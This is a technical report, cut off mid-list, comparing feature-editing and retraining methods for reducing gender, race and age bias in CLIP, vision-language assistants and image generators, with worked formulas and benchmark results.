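# Debiasing multimodal models by editing features or by retraining: what each approach can and cannot guarantee

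## What is bias in a multimodal model, and what would count as a guarantee?

A multimodal model is a machine-learning system that handles more than one kind of data, most often images and text. Its developers train it on very large collections of pictures and captions, mostly scraped from the web, and it picks up the social patterns in them, such as captions that put "nurse" near "female" and "doctor" near "male", or photographs of smiling people that show women more often than men. Here, a model is biased when its output depends without good reason on a protected attribute, a trait such as gender, age or race. Debiasing tries to remove that dependence. Researchers generally either edit the model's internal representations without changing its weights, or train the model or a small added part until its outputs look fairer.

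The words "without good reason" matter because a search for "a female doctor" ought to return women. *SANER* (Hirota, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows an image generator drawing men for that prompt after a debiasing step had stripped gender from its text encoder. Bias measurements also depend on how gender was recorded. Most datasets use the gender that annotators perceived from a photograph, usually with two options, and this may not match how the person identifies.

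### Three kinds of model, and how each goes wrong

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known dual encoder. One network turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers (512 in a common version), and a second network does the same for a text. Training pulls the embeddings of matching images and captions together. The cosine similarity of an image and a text is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. To search for images, CLIP embeds the query and ranks the images by their cosine similarity to it. CLIP can also classify images without further training ("zero-shot"). For example, it can embed "a photo of a landbird" and "a photo of a waterbird" and pick the one with the higher cosine similarity to the image.

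CLIP returns mostly men for the query "A photo of a CEO", as *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (An, Jang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates. Wang, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, had already found a similar pattern more broadly in image searches with queries that mention no gender. On one standard test set, about 64% of the images CLIP retrieved showed men, according to the summary in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), an audit of a large web dataset.

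A vision-language assistant answers questions about images in text. LLaVA and InternVL, both open and widely used, join an image encoder to a large language model. In *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2024) tested 22 open assistants with photographs of single people and questions that a photograph can't answer, such as whether the person is able to work under pressure. The assistants could answer yes, no or unsure. They associated working under pressure and leading more with men. They associated five of the 21 skills, including multitasking and following protocols, more with women, along with the occupations nurse, secretary and receptionist. The researchers had first removed photographs that revealed a person's job, so uniforms or workplaces are less likely to explain the result.

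Text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion XL convert a prompt into an embedding that guides image generation. In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) asked this model for "a person who works as" each of 83 professions, ten pictures per profession. On average, 83% of a profession's pictures showed its more frequent gender. Because samples this small are often uneven by chance, a generator that chose each person's gender by a fair coin toss would still average about 62%, and the bias is the excess over that figure.

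### Measuring it

The usual measure for image search is MaxSkew. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, devised it for LinkedIn's search for job candidates. For each group a, and for the top k results,

Skew@k(a) = ln( share of a among the top k ÷ reference share of a )

and MaxSkew@k is the largest of these values over all groups. Suppose the top 100 results for a query contain 80 men, from a pool that is half men. For men the ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and ln 1.6 is about 0.47. For women it is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and ln 0.4 is about −0.92. MaxSkew@100 is therefore 0.47. Perfect balance gives 0, and with two groups and an even reference the worst possible value is ln 2, about 0.69. With nine age bands the ceiling rises to ln 9, about 2.2, so a higher score for age than for gender need not mean more bias.

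Many papers multiply the figure by 100. Hirota and colleagues report 33.7 for the original CLIP on occupation queries over FairFace, a set of face photographs with gender, age and race labels. A constant 70/30 split would give roughly the same value.

Published MaxSkew values are hard to compare because studies calculate them differently. Hirota and colleagues use an even split as the reference share, as do Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023) in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*. Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, use each group's share of the pool instead. If 70% of the pool and 70% of the results are men, MaxSkew is 0.34 with the even reference and 0 with the pool reference. Zhao and colleagues take the absolute value of each logarithm before picking the largest, which raises the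 80/20 example from 0.47 to 0.92. MaxSkew also does not measure relevance. A random shuffle of a balanced pool would score close to zero but be useless as a search engine, so several of these studies also report recall, the share of queries for which the right image appears near the top.

In classification, average accuracy can hide poor accuracy on small groups. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a network to tell blond from dark hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Hair colour and gender together divide the photographs into four groups, and the smallest, blond men, made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs. On new photographs, the network was 94.8% accurate overall but 41.1% accurate on the group where it did worst, a figure called its worst-group accuracy. CLIP, with no training for the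 task, has a smaller gap. Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, report 87.6% accuracy overall and 72.8% for the worst group.

The equal-opportunity gap comes from a criterion in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). It is the difference between groups in the true positive rate, such as the fraction of actual nurses of each gender that the model labels "nurse". In a worked example in *Fairness Metrics* (2020), rates of 0.7 and 0.4 give a gap of 0.3. With many classes, the reported gap depends a good deal on how the per-class gaps are summarized. On FACET, a set of photographs labelled by occupation, Lian and colleagues find that CLIP's gap between men and women averages 8.9 points but is 49.8 in the worst occupation. A poor model can also have a gap of zero, for example if the rate is 0.4 for both groups, which is one reason to report worst-group accuracy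 as well.

To measure bias in assistants, Girrbach and colleagues take one trait, skill or occupation at a time and compare the average probability of "yes" for photographs of men with that for photographs of women. They use a t-test to check whether the two averages differ significantly (p < 0.001), and a model's score is the share of items with a significant difference. Three InternVL2 models score above 80% on the 40 occupations. The score doesn't reflect the size of the differences. Each of the study's five image sets has 500 photographs of each gender, so a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation is enough to count. An assistant that gave every photograph the same answer would get the best possible score, zero, even if that answer weren't sensible.

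Image generators have no pool to compare with, so their bias has to be measured against an even split. Lian and colleagues subtract the even share from each group's share of the generated pictures, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. An 80/20 split gives 0.42. Stable Diffusion 2.1 averages 0.48 over 34 occupations, about what an 84/16 split in every occupation would produce.

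### Editing features or retraining

Feature-level debiasing changes a model's internal representations along identified features or directions while the weights stay fixed. Its plainest form is the projection that Chuang and colleagues applied to CLIP. Embed "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman", set the two embeddings side by side as the columns of a matrix U, and multiply every text embedding by

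P = I − U(UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. Nothing of the result lies along either column. The formula gives P directly, with no training.

DeBiasLens, the method of An and colleagues, edits individual features of an embedding. It passes the embedding through a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites it as a few active features, called latents, out of many and then rebuilds it. The researchers look for latents that are active for nearly everyone in one group but not in the others, switch them off, and rebuild the embedding without them.

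Training-based debiasing uses a fairness objective or balanced data to change the model's weights or to train a module or prompt added to the model. Examples include fine-tuning all the weights and LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

Almost every method trains something, so this report counts a method as training-based if its training objective concerns fairness and as feature-level if it doesn't. DeBiasLens (An and colleagues) is feature-level because it trains its autoencoder only to rebuild embeddings from few features, using face images or captions without attribute labels. The labels are used later, to pick the latents. SANER (Hirota and colleagues) also leaves CLIP frozen, but it is training-based because it adds a small layer and trains it to place a neutral sentence such as "A person is eating salad" at equal distance from its "woman" and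 "man" versions, which is a fairness objective.

PRISM also counts as retraining, because Molahasani and colleagues learn its projection by gradient descent. They use scene descriptions from a language model and train the projection to keep descriptions of the same class close whatever the background or gender. Their variant PRISM-mini computes its projection from the closed formula above, so it is feature-level. At run time both methods multiply an embedding by a matrix, and they differ only in how they obtain that matrix. Comparing retraining with feature editing is therefore partly a comparison between ways of finding an edit.

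Editing representations does not make a method interpretable either. An and colleagues list plain projection as not interpretable, along with SANER. Zhao and colleagues, who remove several directions found by trained classifiers, call each one "human-inspectable". Both are partly right, because one can see which prompts or labels produced a direction but not what else lies along it. In an example from Lian and colleagues, the columns of U come from "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". The space they span contains much of what the two sentences share, so the projection deletes part of "doctor" along with the gender.

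### Three strengths of claim

Some claims about these methods are proved for a stated class of cases. Lian and colleagues prove that their edit turns an embedding through a smaller angle than a full projection would, and they give a formula for the amount. The theorem applies to any embedding in the model's shared space that has some component along the attribute directions and some outside them. They say that this result about angles does not guarantee scores on a task. In their own test on COCO, a set of captioned photographs, the share of queries with the right image among the top five fell from 83.8% to 81.1%.

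Other claims are true by construction on the data used for fitting. Because PU = 0, the similarity to "a photo of a man" and to "a photo of a woman" is exactly zero after a plain projection. This guarantee doesn't extend to "gentleman", or to gender as it shows in photographs. Zhao and colleagues removed five gender directions from the embeddings of FairFace images, and a new linear classifier trained on what was left still recovered gender 68% of the time, compared with 95% before the edit and 50% for guessing. Training has a similar limit. The hair-colour network of Sagawa and colleagues was at least 99.9% accurate on every group in its training photographs, but the 41.1% figure came from new photographs.

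Everything else, including nearly every claim about the fairness of outputs, is measured on a benchmark. When An and colleagues applied DeBiasLens to the text encoder of one version of CLIP, MaxSkew for adjective queries fell from 21.9 to 7.1. On a larger version it fell only from 19.9 to 16.3, and for activity queries it rose from 23.2 to 26.9. A measured result applies only to the model, images and prompts that produced it. The models tested in this field are mostly versions of CLIP, open assistants of modest size and open image generators. The strongest models of 2026 have largely not been tested, partly because the yes-answer test of Girrbach and colleagues needs the probability of each answer, which companies generally do not expose for models they serve online.

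### What a user might want guaranteed

Someone who has to decide whether to put a debiased model to work could reasonably ask for four things:

- A person can understand the intervention, meaning which feature it changes and why the output changes with it.
- The attribute is really gone from the representation, so that nobody can train a classifier to recover it. For linear classifiers there is a precise version of this, linear guardedness.
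- Fairness extends to attributes and data for which nobody designed or tuned the method.
- The model keeps its general ability.

These can conflict. A text encoder that has lost all gender information cannot pass on a request for a female doctor, so complete removal also removes some ability by definition. Meeting one also does not ensure meeting another. Plain projection is a one-line formula that anyone can recompute, but in the FairFace tests of Hirota and colleagues it lowered CLIP's gender MaxSkew for adjective queries from 22.9 to 15.4 and raised it for occupation queries from 33.7 to 37.4.

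## How does feature-level debiasing work?

### Removing a direction

The simplest edit removes one direction from an embedding. CLIP turns "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman" into two embeddings. The phrases differ only in gender, so subtracting one embedding from the other gives a direction that mostly represents gender. Projection then removes the part of any other embedding that lies along that direction.

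Suppose embeddings had three numbers instead of 512, with "man" at (0.8, 0.6, 0) and "woman" at (0.8, −0.6, 0). Their difference points along the second axis. If "a photo of a doctor" is at (0.6, 0.3, 0.74), its cosine similarity is 0.66 to "man" and 0.30 to "woman". Removing its component along the second axis leaves (0.6, 0, 0.74), which has the same similarity to both, about 0.50.

The projection in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* removes more than gender, because it deletes the whole plane that the two prompt embeddings span. In the example, that plane contains the first two axes, so "doctor" shrinks to (0, 0, 0.74). This also removes what "man" and "woman" have in common, roughly "a photo of a person", which the first axis held.

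Guimard, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *SEM*, measured the effect on real embeddings. For 100 professions, they projected the embeddings of sentences such as "a photo of a female doctor" and compared the results with the original embedding of "a photo of a doctor". The average cosine similarity was only 0.415. The male and female versions of a profession were also slightly less similar after projection (0.916, down from 0.956), probably because removing a large shared part makes the remaining differences proportionally bigger.

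Chuang and colleagues knew that two prompts give a noisy estimate of gender, and they added a calibration step. It uses pairs of sentences that should mean the same once gender is gone, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". Starting from the plain projection P₀, they look for the matrix P that minimizes

‖P − P₀‖² + (λ/n) Σ ‖Pzᵢ − Pzⱼ‖²

where the sum runs over n pairs of embeddings zᵢ and zⱼ. The first term keeps P near the plain projection, and the second pulls the members of each pair together. The solution is again a formula:

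P* = P₀ (I + (λ/n) Σ (zᵢ − zⱼ)(zᵢ − zⱼ)ᵀ)⁻¹

The inverse shrinks an embedding along the directions in which the pairs differ. For example, with one pair whose embeddings are 0.3 apart and λ at its default of 1,000, the component along their difference shrinks to 1/(1 + 1,000 × 0.09), or 1/91, of its original size.

Calibration made a large difference on Waterbirds, a test set in which the background (land or water) misleads a model about the kind of bird. Plain projection raised worst-group accuracy for one version of CLIP from 39.6% to 48.1%, while calibrated projection raised it to 74.0%. Results for image search varied by model. Over ten queries such as "a photo of a smart person", calibrated projection halved gender MaxSkew on CLIP ViT-B/32, from 0.206 to 0.102, but MaxSkew was still 0.200 on the larger ViT-L/14.

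Other groups' tests of projection also gave mixed results. With stereotype queries such as "a photo of a criminal", Guimard and colleagues found that plain projection raised gender MaxSkew from 0.346 to 0.521 on ViT-B/16 but lowered it from 0.326 to 0.164 on ViT-L/14. Projection with calibration did worse than plain projection on both models, at 0.596 and 0.206. For race, *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (2026) reports almost no change on ViT-B/16 (0.528 to 0.518) and a rise on ViT-B/32 (0.568 to 0.595). The formula controls only the similarity to a few chosen sentences, so each model needs its own test.

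Gender also occupies more than one direction. Zhao and colleagues train a linear classifier to predict gender from image embeddings, remove the directions it relies on, and repeat with a new classifier trained on what remains. A single round lowers the accuracy of a new gender classifier only from 94.7% to 92.9%. After the last round, they average the embeddings of the images whose gender is hardest for a classifier to predict, take that average's component along the removed directions, and add this same vector to every edited embedding. This keeps the edited embeddings near ordinary ones without restoring any difference between people.

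A single number in a CLIP embedding mixes many concepts, so editing one concept at a time requires first rewriting the embedding in other terms. An earlier method, SFID, instead overwrites the 100 numbers (out of 512) that best predict an attribute such as gender. When Zhao and colleagues tried it, a linear classifier still recovered gender 94.0% of the time. Of the 100 numbers most useful for predicting gender, 31 were also among the top 100 for age and 37 among the top 100 for race. Only 40 were still in the top 100 for gender on a second set of photographs.

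### Rewriting an embedding as separate features

A sparse autoencoder does that rewriting. It has an encoder, which turns an embedding v into a longer list of latents z, and a decoder, which turns z back into an approximation v̂ of the embedding:

z = ReLU(W_enc(v − b₁))

v̂ = W_dec z + b₂

W_enc and W_dec are matrices, b₁ and b₂ are constant vectors, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each latent has its own column in W_dec, a direction in the embedding space, and v̂ is a sum of these directions weighted by how active each latent is. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to minimize

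‖v − v̂‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes total activity, which pushes most latents to exactly zero for any given input. Some versions enforce this sparsity directly by keeping only the most active latents. An and colleagues keep 20, and their autoencoder has eight times as many latents as the embedding has dimensions.

They use a "Matryoshka" variant, named after the nested dolls, as do Guimard and colleagues. Its loss adds up the reconstruction errors for several nested sets of latents, from small to large. The small sets have to reconstruct the embedding reasonably well on their own, so they tend to capture broad features, while the latents found only in the larger sets add detail.

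This loss has no term for gender. A latent for "woman" appears only if it helps rebuild the training examples, so the choice of training data matters a good deal. When An and colleagues trained on CelebA, the latent they picked for "female" also responded to a hairstyle. A latent learned from short biographies combined "male" with the word "practice". Latents learned from FairFace, which contains little besides cropped faces, mostly represented the demographic groups.

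Latents separate concepts clearly better than raw embeddings do, but still far from fully. Guimard and colleagues wrote sentences that combined each of 100 professions with each gender, and trained a linear classifier to recognize the profession. They then tried to predict gender from that classifier's output scores alone. If profession and gender were fully separate, this prediction would be right about 50% of the time. It was right 92.3% of the time with ordinary ViT-B/16 embeddings and 80.0% with latents. In the same test for race, where guessing among seven groups would be right 14.3% of the time, accuracy was 95.7% with the embeddings and 75.5% with latents.

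### Switching latents off

DeBiasLens, the method of An and colleagues, has four steps:

1. Train the autoencoder, without attribute labels, on embeddings of FairFace photographs (for CLIP's image encoder) or of captions from COCO (for its text encoder).
2. Run labelled examples through it. For each group, list the latents that are active for at least 90% of the group's members, and strike out any that reach 90% in another group as well. Of those left, take the one with the highest average activity in the group.
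3. For each new input, set the chosen latents to zero and decode the rest.
4. Blend the result with the original embedding, v′ = αv̂ + (1 − α)v, where α is the mixing weight, normally 0.6.

The selection rule in the second step admits some latents that are common in both groups. It excludes a latent only if it is active for at least 90% of both women and men. A latent active for 99% of women and 98% of men, perhaps one for "face", is therefore excluded. A latent active for 96% of women and 12% of men passes, as it should. But a latent active for 93% of women and 85% of men also passes, because 85% is below the cutoff. Only the ranking by average activity keeps such latents from being chosen, and it measures how strongly a latent responds within one group, without comparing the two.

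The third and fourth steps are easiest to follow with numbers. Take a photograph of a man with the embedding v = (0.7, 0.5, 0.5), and suppose that three latents are active:

| Latent | Activity | Decoder direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.6 | (1, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0, 0) |
| Male | 0.5 | (0.2, 1, 0) | (0.1, 0.5, 0) |
| Glasses | 0.4 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0.4) |

With the constants at zero, the contributions add up to (0.7, 0.5, 0.4), which misses the original by 0.1 in the third place. Switching off "male" leaves (0.6, 0, 0.4). Blending 60% of that with 40% of the original gives

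v′ = 0.6 × (0.6, 0, 0.4) + 0.4 × (0.7, 0.5, 0.5) = (0.64, 0.20, 0.44)

The second number, which carried most of the gender, falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and not to zero, because 40% of the original embedding comes back in. The first falls a little because the "male" direction was not purely about gender. The third falls even though nobody touched "glasses", simply because the autoencoder rebuilt it imperfectly. In general,

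v′ = v − α × (contribution of the switched-off latents) − α × (rebuilding error)

so some of the change in a model's behaviour may come from the last term. To find out how much, one can switch off random latents instead, a control that An and colleagues also ran. Raising α removes more of the attribute but costs general ability.

The table gives the gender MaxSkew (multiplied by 100) that An and colleagues report for the top 1,000 FairFace results on ViT-B/16. SANER is the trained method included for comparison. BendVLM computes a new correction for each query.

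| Method | Adjectives | Occupations | Activities | Stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited CLIP | 21.9 | 33.5 | 19.8 | 32.5 |
| Plain projection | 15.4 | 37.4 | 15.0 | 52.0 |
| DeBiasLens, text encoder | 7.1 | 16.2 | 14.2 | 8.1 |
| DeBiasLens, image encoder | 14.2 | 21.5 | 20.0 | 18.3 |
| DeBiasLens, both encoders | 11.1 | 19.4 | 18.0 | 10.3 |
| SANER | 8.9 | 14.5 | 7.7 | not reported |
| BendVLM | 10.8 | 10.2 | 9.8 | 9.1 |

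Editing the text encoder works much better here than projection, and it beats SANER on adjectives. SANER does better on occupations (14.5 against 16.2) and much better on activities (7.7 against 14.2). The SANER figures match those Hirota and colleagues published earlier, and unedited CLIP started from slightly different values in their tests. Gaps of a point or two therefore mean little, but the gap on activities is too wide to be explained by the different starting values. Editing the image encoder did not reduce bias on activity queries, and editing both encoders always gave a result between those of the two single edits.

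On a larger version of CLIP, ViT-L/14 with higher-resolution images, the image edit instead beats the text edit in all four columns. On occupations, for instance, the image edit scores 20.4, the text edit 27.6 and unedited CLIP 31.5. An and colleagues suggest that image resolution is the reason, but the two versions of CLIP also differ in size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of resolution. Someone applying the method to a new model would have to try both encoders.

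The same edit also works inside an assistant, because an assistant has an image encoder. An and colleagues tested this with the yes-answer test of Girrbach and colleagues. For InternVL2-8B, the share of items with a significant gender difference fell by 40 to 50%. The effect on LLaVA-1.5-7B was weaker. The number of occupations with a significant difference fell from 14 to 13 of 40, and the number of skills fell from 15 to 13 of 21. With the mixing weight at 1, these numbers fell to 9 and 6.

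InternVL2-8B also answered questions that the picture can't settle, where the right answer is that one cannot tell. Accuracy rose from 83.8% to 86.7% on questions about gender and from 43.1% to 47.5% on questions about age.

### Turning latents up and down

DeBiasLens switches off the same latents for every input, whereas SEM, the method of Guimard and colleagues, adjusts every latent by an amount that depends on the query. SEM edits only text embeddings and needs no photographs. Its autoencoder has 16,384 latents, and the researchers train it once for each version of CLIP on 8.5 million web captions, which takes about an hour and a half on one GPU.

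For a query such as "a photo of a doctor", each latent gets two scores between 0 and 1. The content score is the share of 328 neutral sentences, about firefighters, puppies, canyons and so on, that activate the latent less than the query does. A score of 0.95 means the query activates the latent more than 95% of those sentences do.

To compute a latent's bias score, the researchers measure its activity on 20 sentences about each group, such as "a portrait of a man". They take the median for each group and rank it twice, once against the latent's activity on the neutral sentences and once against its activity on the sentences about the other groups. They keep the lower rank, so a latent that responds to people of every kind does not count as biased. The bias score is the highest rank kept for any group.

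The two scores combine into a multiplier,

M = (1 + content − bias)²

and the latent's new activity is

M × (activity for the query) + (1 − M) × (median activity over the neutral sentences)

Suppose a "male" latent has a content score of 0.60 and a bias score of 0.95 for "doctor". Then M = 0.65², or about 0.42. If the latent's neutral level is 0.1, SEM reduces its activity from 0.8 to about 0.40. A "medicine" latent with scores of 0.98 and 0.30 has M = 1.68², or about 2.8, so SEM amplifies it. M can be anything from 0 to 4.

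When both scores are high, M is close to 1 and the latent stays almost unchanged. This is useful for the query "a female doctor", because the "female" latent scores high on content and SEM keeps it, whereas projection would delete it. But the formula doesn't distinguish a gender the user asked for from one the model supplied, so it can also preserve a stereotype. If CLIP associates doctors with men so strongly that "doctor" activates the "male" latent more than nearly every neutral sentence does, the content score is again high and SEM keeps the latent.

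SEM comes in three variants, depending on what the user can provide:

- SEM-i needs no description of the bias. A language model writes ten paraphrases of the query, the content score uses their median activity, and the multiplier is the square of the content score alone. Whatever the paraphrases do not strongly activate moves towards its neutral level.
- SEM-b uses the sentences about each group and the full multiplier.
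- SEM-bi uses both the paraphrases and the sentences about each group.

The content term is essential for some tasks. When Guimard and colleagues dropped it and used (1 − bias)², worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with ViT-B/16 fell from 43.3% to 8.1%. Latents for water backgrounds presumably also help to recognize waterbirds, so turning them down without strengthening any others removes information about the bird. On several retrieval tests, though, dropping the term made the results fairer.

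PRISM, which learns its projection by gradient descent, is the natural trained comparison for SEM-bi because both use bias descriptions and query-specific text. Guimard and colleagues ran both on FairFace with stereotype queries and measured MaxSkew among the top 500 results:

| Model and attribute | Unedited CLIP | SEM-bi | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, race | 0.795 | 0.749 | 0.643 |
| ViT-B/16, gender | 0.346 | 0.256 | 0.284 |
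| ViT-L/14, race | 0.798 | 0.624 | 0.614 |
| ViT-L/14, gender | 0.326 | 0.299 | 0.230 |

PRISM is ahead in three of the four rows, though only barely in the third. Oddly, SEM-i, which receives no information about race, did better on race with ViT-B/16 (0.691) than the two variants that receive it.

In classification the outcome depends on the task. These are worst-group accuracies from the same study, in percent, on hair colour in CelebA and on Waterbirds:

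| Version of CLIP | CelebA: unedited | SEM-bi | PRISM | Waterbirds: unedited | SEM-bi | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 61.2 | 71.8 | 67.9 | 25.0 | 54.5 | 60.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | 78.0 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 39.6 | 68.4 | 65.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.8 | 80.3 | 76.3 | 39.4 | 52.5 | 63.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 50.2 | 74.1 | 68.8 | 49.9 | 54.1 | 67.2 |

SEM-bi leads on CelebA in three of four model versions, and PRISM leads on Waterbirds in three of four. The exception on Waterbirds is ViT-L/14, the result highlighted in the SEM paper's text. SEM-bi's score there is 67.6% in the text but 68.4% in the results table. The table's figure fits the reported gap of 15.1 points below the average accuracy of 83.5%, and either figure would beat PRISM's 65.7%. PRISM has a higher average accuracy on that test, at 91.8%.

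PRISM needs new training for each task and each bias, whereas SEM reuses one autoencoder and needs only new sentences. BendVLM, which uses labelled photographs to place each query at an equal distance from the groups, does better than either method on the FairFace searches. With ViT-B/16, its gender MaxSkew is 0.105, or 0.092 when it starts from SEM's embeddings. On Waterbirds, however, BendVLM's worst-group accuracy with ViT-B/16 is 24.0%, slightly below the 25.0% of unedited CLIP.

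### Projecting along a direction built from latents

Latents can also help find a better direction for projection. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such method, S&P TopK ("selection and projection"), which edits image embeddings using the encoder's weights rather than the decoder's. A latent's encoder weights determine which embeddings activate it, while its decoder direction determines what it adds to the rebuilt embedding.

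The method first needs reference photographs with gender labels. For every latent, the researchers compare how its raw score, before any cut-off to zero, is distributed among the women and among the men, and they keep the 16 latents whose distributions lie furthest apart. They then fit a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, that predicts gender from those 16 scores and gives each latent a weight wⱼ. The weighted sum of the encoder vectors eⱼ is the direction to remove:

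u = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₁₆e₁₆

x′ = x − u(uᵀx)/(uᵀu)

The weights solve the problem plain projection had with "man" and "woman". According to Bărbălau and colleagues, latents rarely represent "male" or "female" alone and are closer to "human and male" or "human and female". Removing them one by one would also delete what makes the picture look like a person, including the hair. The classifier gives one gender's latents positive weights and the other's negative weights, so the shared "human" part largely cancels and u is close to "male minus female".

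The formula also guarantees that the classifier that produced the weights gives every edited photograph the same score. This guarantee does not extend to a new classifier or to search results.

Bărbălau and colleagues measured gender bias in search results with the KL divergence, which is zero when the gender mix among the top 500 results matches that of the dataset and grows as the two mixes differ more. Their "regular SAE" baseline picks latents by the weights of a linear classifier and subtracts only their contributions from the embedding, so unlike DeBiasLens it adds no reconstruction error. On CelebA, this baseline increased the KL divergence from 0.114 for untreated embeddings to 0.260, while S&P TopK reduced it from the same starting point to 0.079.

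This is weaker evidence against switching latents off than it first appears. The baseline's result varied a great deal between test splits (±0.154), and the choice of latents accounts for much of the failure. Switching off latents chosen by S&P TopK's rule gave a divergence of 0.061, lower than S&P TopK's, although the edited embeddings then predicted hair colour much less accurately. On FairFace, the baseline helped even with its original choice of latents, lowering the divergence from 0.130 to 0.057, close to S&P TopK's 0.048.

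Plain text projection also performs very differently on the two datasets. In figures that Bărbălau and colleagues take from earlier work, it scores 0.071 on CelebA, slightly better than S&P TopK, and 0.340 on FairFace, far worse than no treatment.

As a more direct test of whether the latents help, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the CelebA image embeddings without using the latents, then projected out the direction it found. The divergence rose to 0.146, compared with 0.079 when the direction was restricted to combinations of 16 encoder vectors. Their explanation is that an unrestricted classifier can use anything that correlates with gender in the reference photographs, whereas the restricted one can use only what the selected latents detect. They report this comparison only for CelebA.

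## How does training-based debiasing work?

Training-based methods differ mainly in how much of the model they change. At one end, a developer balances the data and trains the whole model on it. At the other, the developer leaves CLIP's two encoders unchanged and trains only a small layer on top of one of them.

| Approach | What training changes | What stays fixed | Labels it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
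| Balanced training data | All weights | Nothing | Attributes of the people in the data |
| Full fine-tuning with a fairness penalty | All weights | Nothing | Attribute for each training example |
| LoRA | Small matrices added to the original ones | Original weights | Depends on the loss |
| Preference training | All weights or LoRA matrices | Nothing, or the original weights | Pairs of better and worse answers |
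| Learned prompt with an adversary | A few vectors placed before each query | Both encoders | Attribute for each photograph |
| Residual module | A small layer after one encoder | Both encoders | Attributes (DeAR) or only word lists (SANER) |

### Balancing the training data

A developer can drop or reweight examples until, say, men and women appear equally often, both overall and among pictures whose captions mention a doctor. The loss stays the same. For a batch of N image–text pairs, where sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of image i and text j and t is a constant, CLIP's training minimizes

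L_CLIP = −(1/N) Σᵢ log( exp(sᵢᵢ/t) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/t) )

together with the same expression with images and texts swapped. The loss falls as each image moves closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. Many of the methods below keep this term so that the model goes on matching images to texts.

In *CLIP the Bias* (2024), Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested data balancing on CLIP. Balancing tended to improve classification but could hurt retrieval. Fine-tuning on balanced data was better at correcting unequal representation of groups than at correcting associations, such as that between an occupation and a gender.

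Equal numbers do not ensure equal accuracy either. In *FairCLIP*, Luo, Shi and colleagues (2024) collected eye scans and clinical notes from 10,000 patients and trained a linear classifier to detect glaucoma from CLIP's image embeddings. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a random patient with glaucoma gets a higher score than one without it (50% for guessing). Group size can't be the only reason for the gaps they found, because AUC was highest for Asian patients (79.7%), who made up only 8% of the dataset. It was 77.8% for White patients (77% of the dataset) and 73.6% for Black patients (15% of the dataset).

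### Fine-tuning every weight: FairCLIP

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new data. Even without a fairness term in the loss, it can narrow some gaps and widen others. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on their scans and notes with the ordinary loss, AUC rose from 73.6% to 75.7% for Black patients but fell from 84.0% to 74.4% for patients who preferred Spanish. The latter group made up only 1.7% of the dataset, perhaps 34 of the 2,000 test patients, so its AUC is very noisy.

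FairCLIP, the method Luo and colleagues propose, adds a fairness penalty to this training. Take the similarity between each patient's scan and the summary of that patient's own note. These similarities have some distribution D over all patients and a distribution Dₐ within each group a. FairCLIP minimizes

L = L_CLIP + λ Σₐ W(D, Dₐ)

where W is the Sinkhorn distance, a version of the Wasserstein distance that computers can calculate quickly. The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another, counting how much has to move and how far. If the similarities are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 overall but 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in one group, every value has to move by 0.1, and the distance is 0.1. The Sinkhorn version adds a term that favours spread-out ways of moving the values.

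The penalty requires each patient's group but not the diagnosis, although the notes often mention the diagnosis. Luo and colleagues trained a separate model for each attribute. According to the supplement to *FairCLIP* (2024), they fine-tuned CLIP for 10 epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 32. Only about half of random batches that size contain a Spanish speaker, so the code draws an additional sample from each group to estimate that group's distribution.

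To diagnose a patient, the model checks whether the scan is closer to "A photo of glaucoma" or to "A photo of non-glaucoma". One of the fairness measures is the demographic parity difference (DPD), the gap between the highest and lowest share of patients diagnosed with glaucoma in any group. On CLIP ViT-B/16, ordinary fine-tuning gave a DPD for race of 15.4 points and an AUC of 67.8%. FairCLIP reduced the DPD to 6.1 points and raised the AUC to 70.2%.

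Luo and colleagues' results for the larger ViT-L/14 don't support their description of the overall result as a significant improvement in fairness. That model's AUC rose by one to two points, but its DPD grew on all four attributes, for example from 10.1 to 17.8 for race and from 2.9 to 5.8 for gender. A second measure, which compares error rates between groups, also got worse on all four.

A team at the University of Amsterdam then repeated the experiments. Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, found that the published code did not match the published method:

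- It divided each group's scores by their sum before comparing distributions.
- Instead of the similarity between a scan and its own note, it used the sum of the squared similarities between that scan and every note in the batch.
- It chose the best version of the model on the test set, which tends to inflate results.

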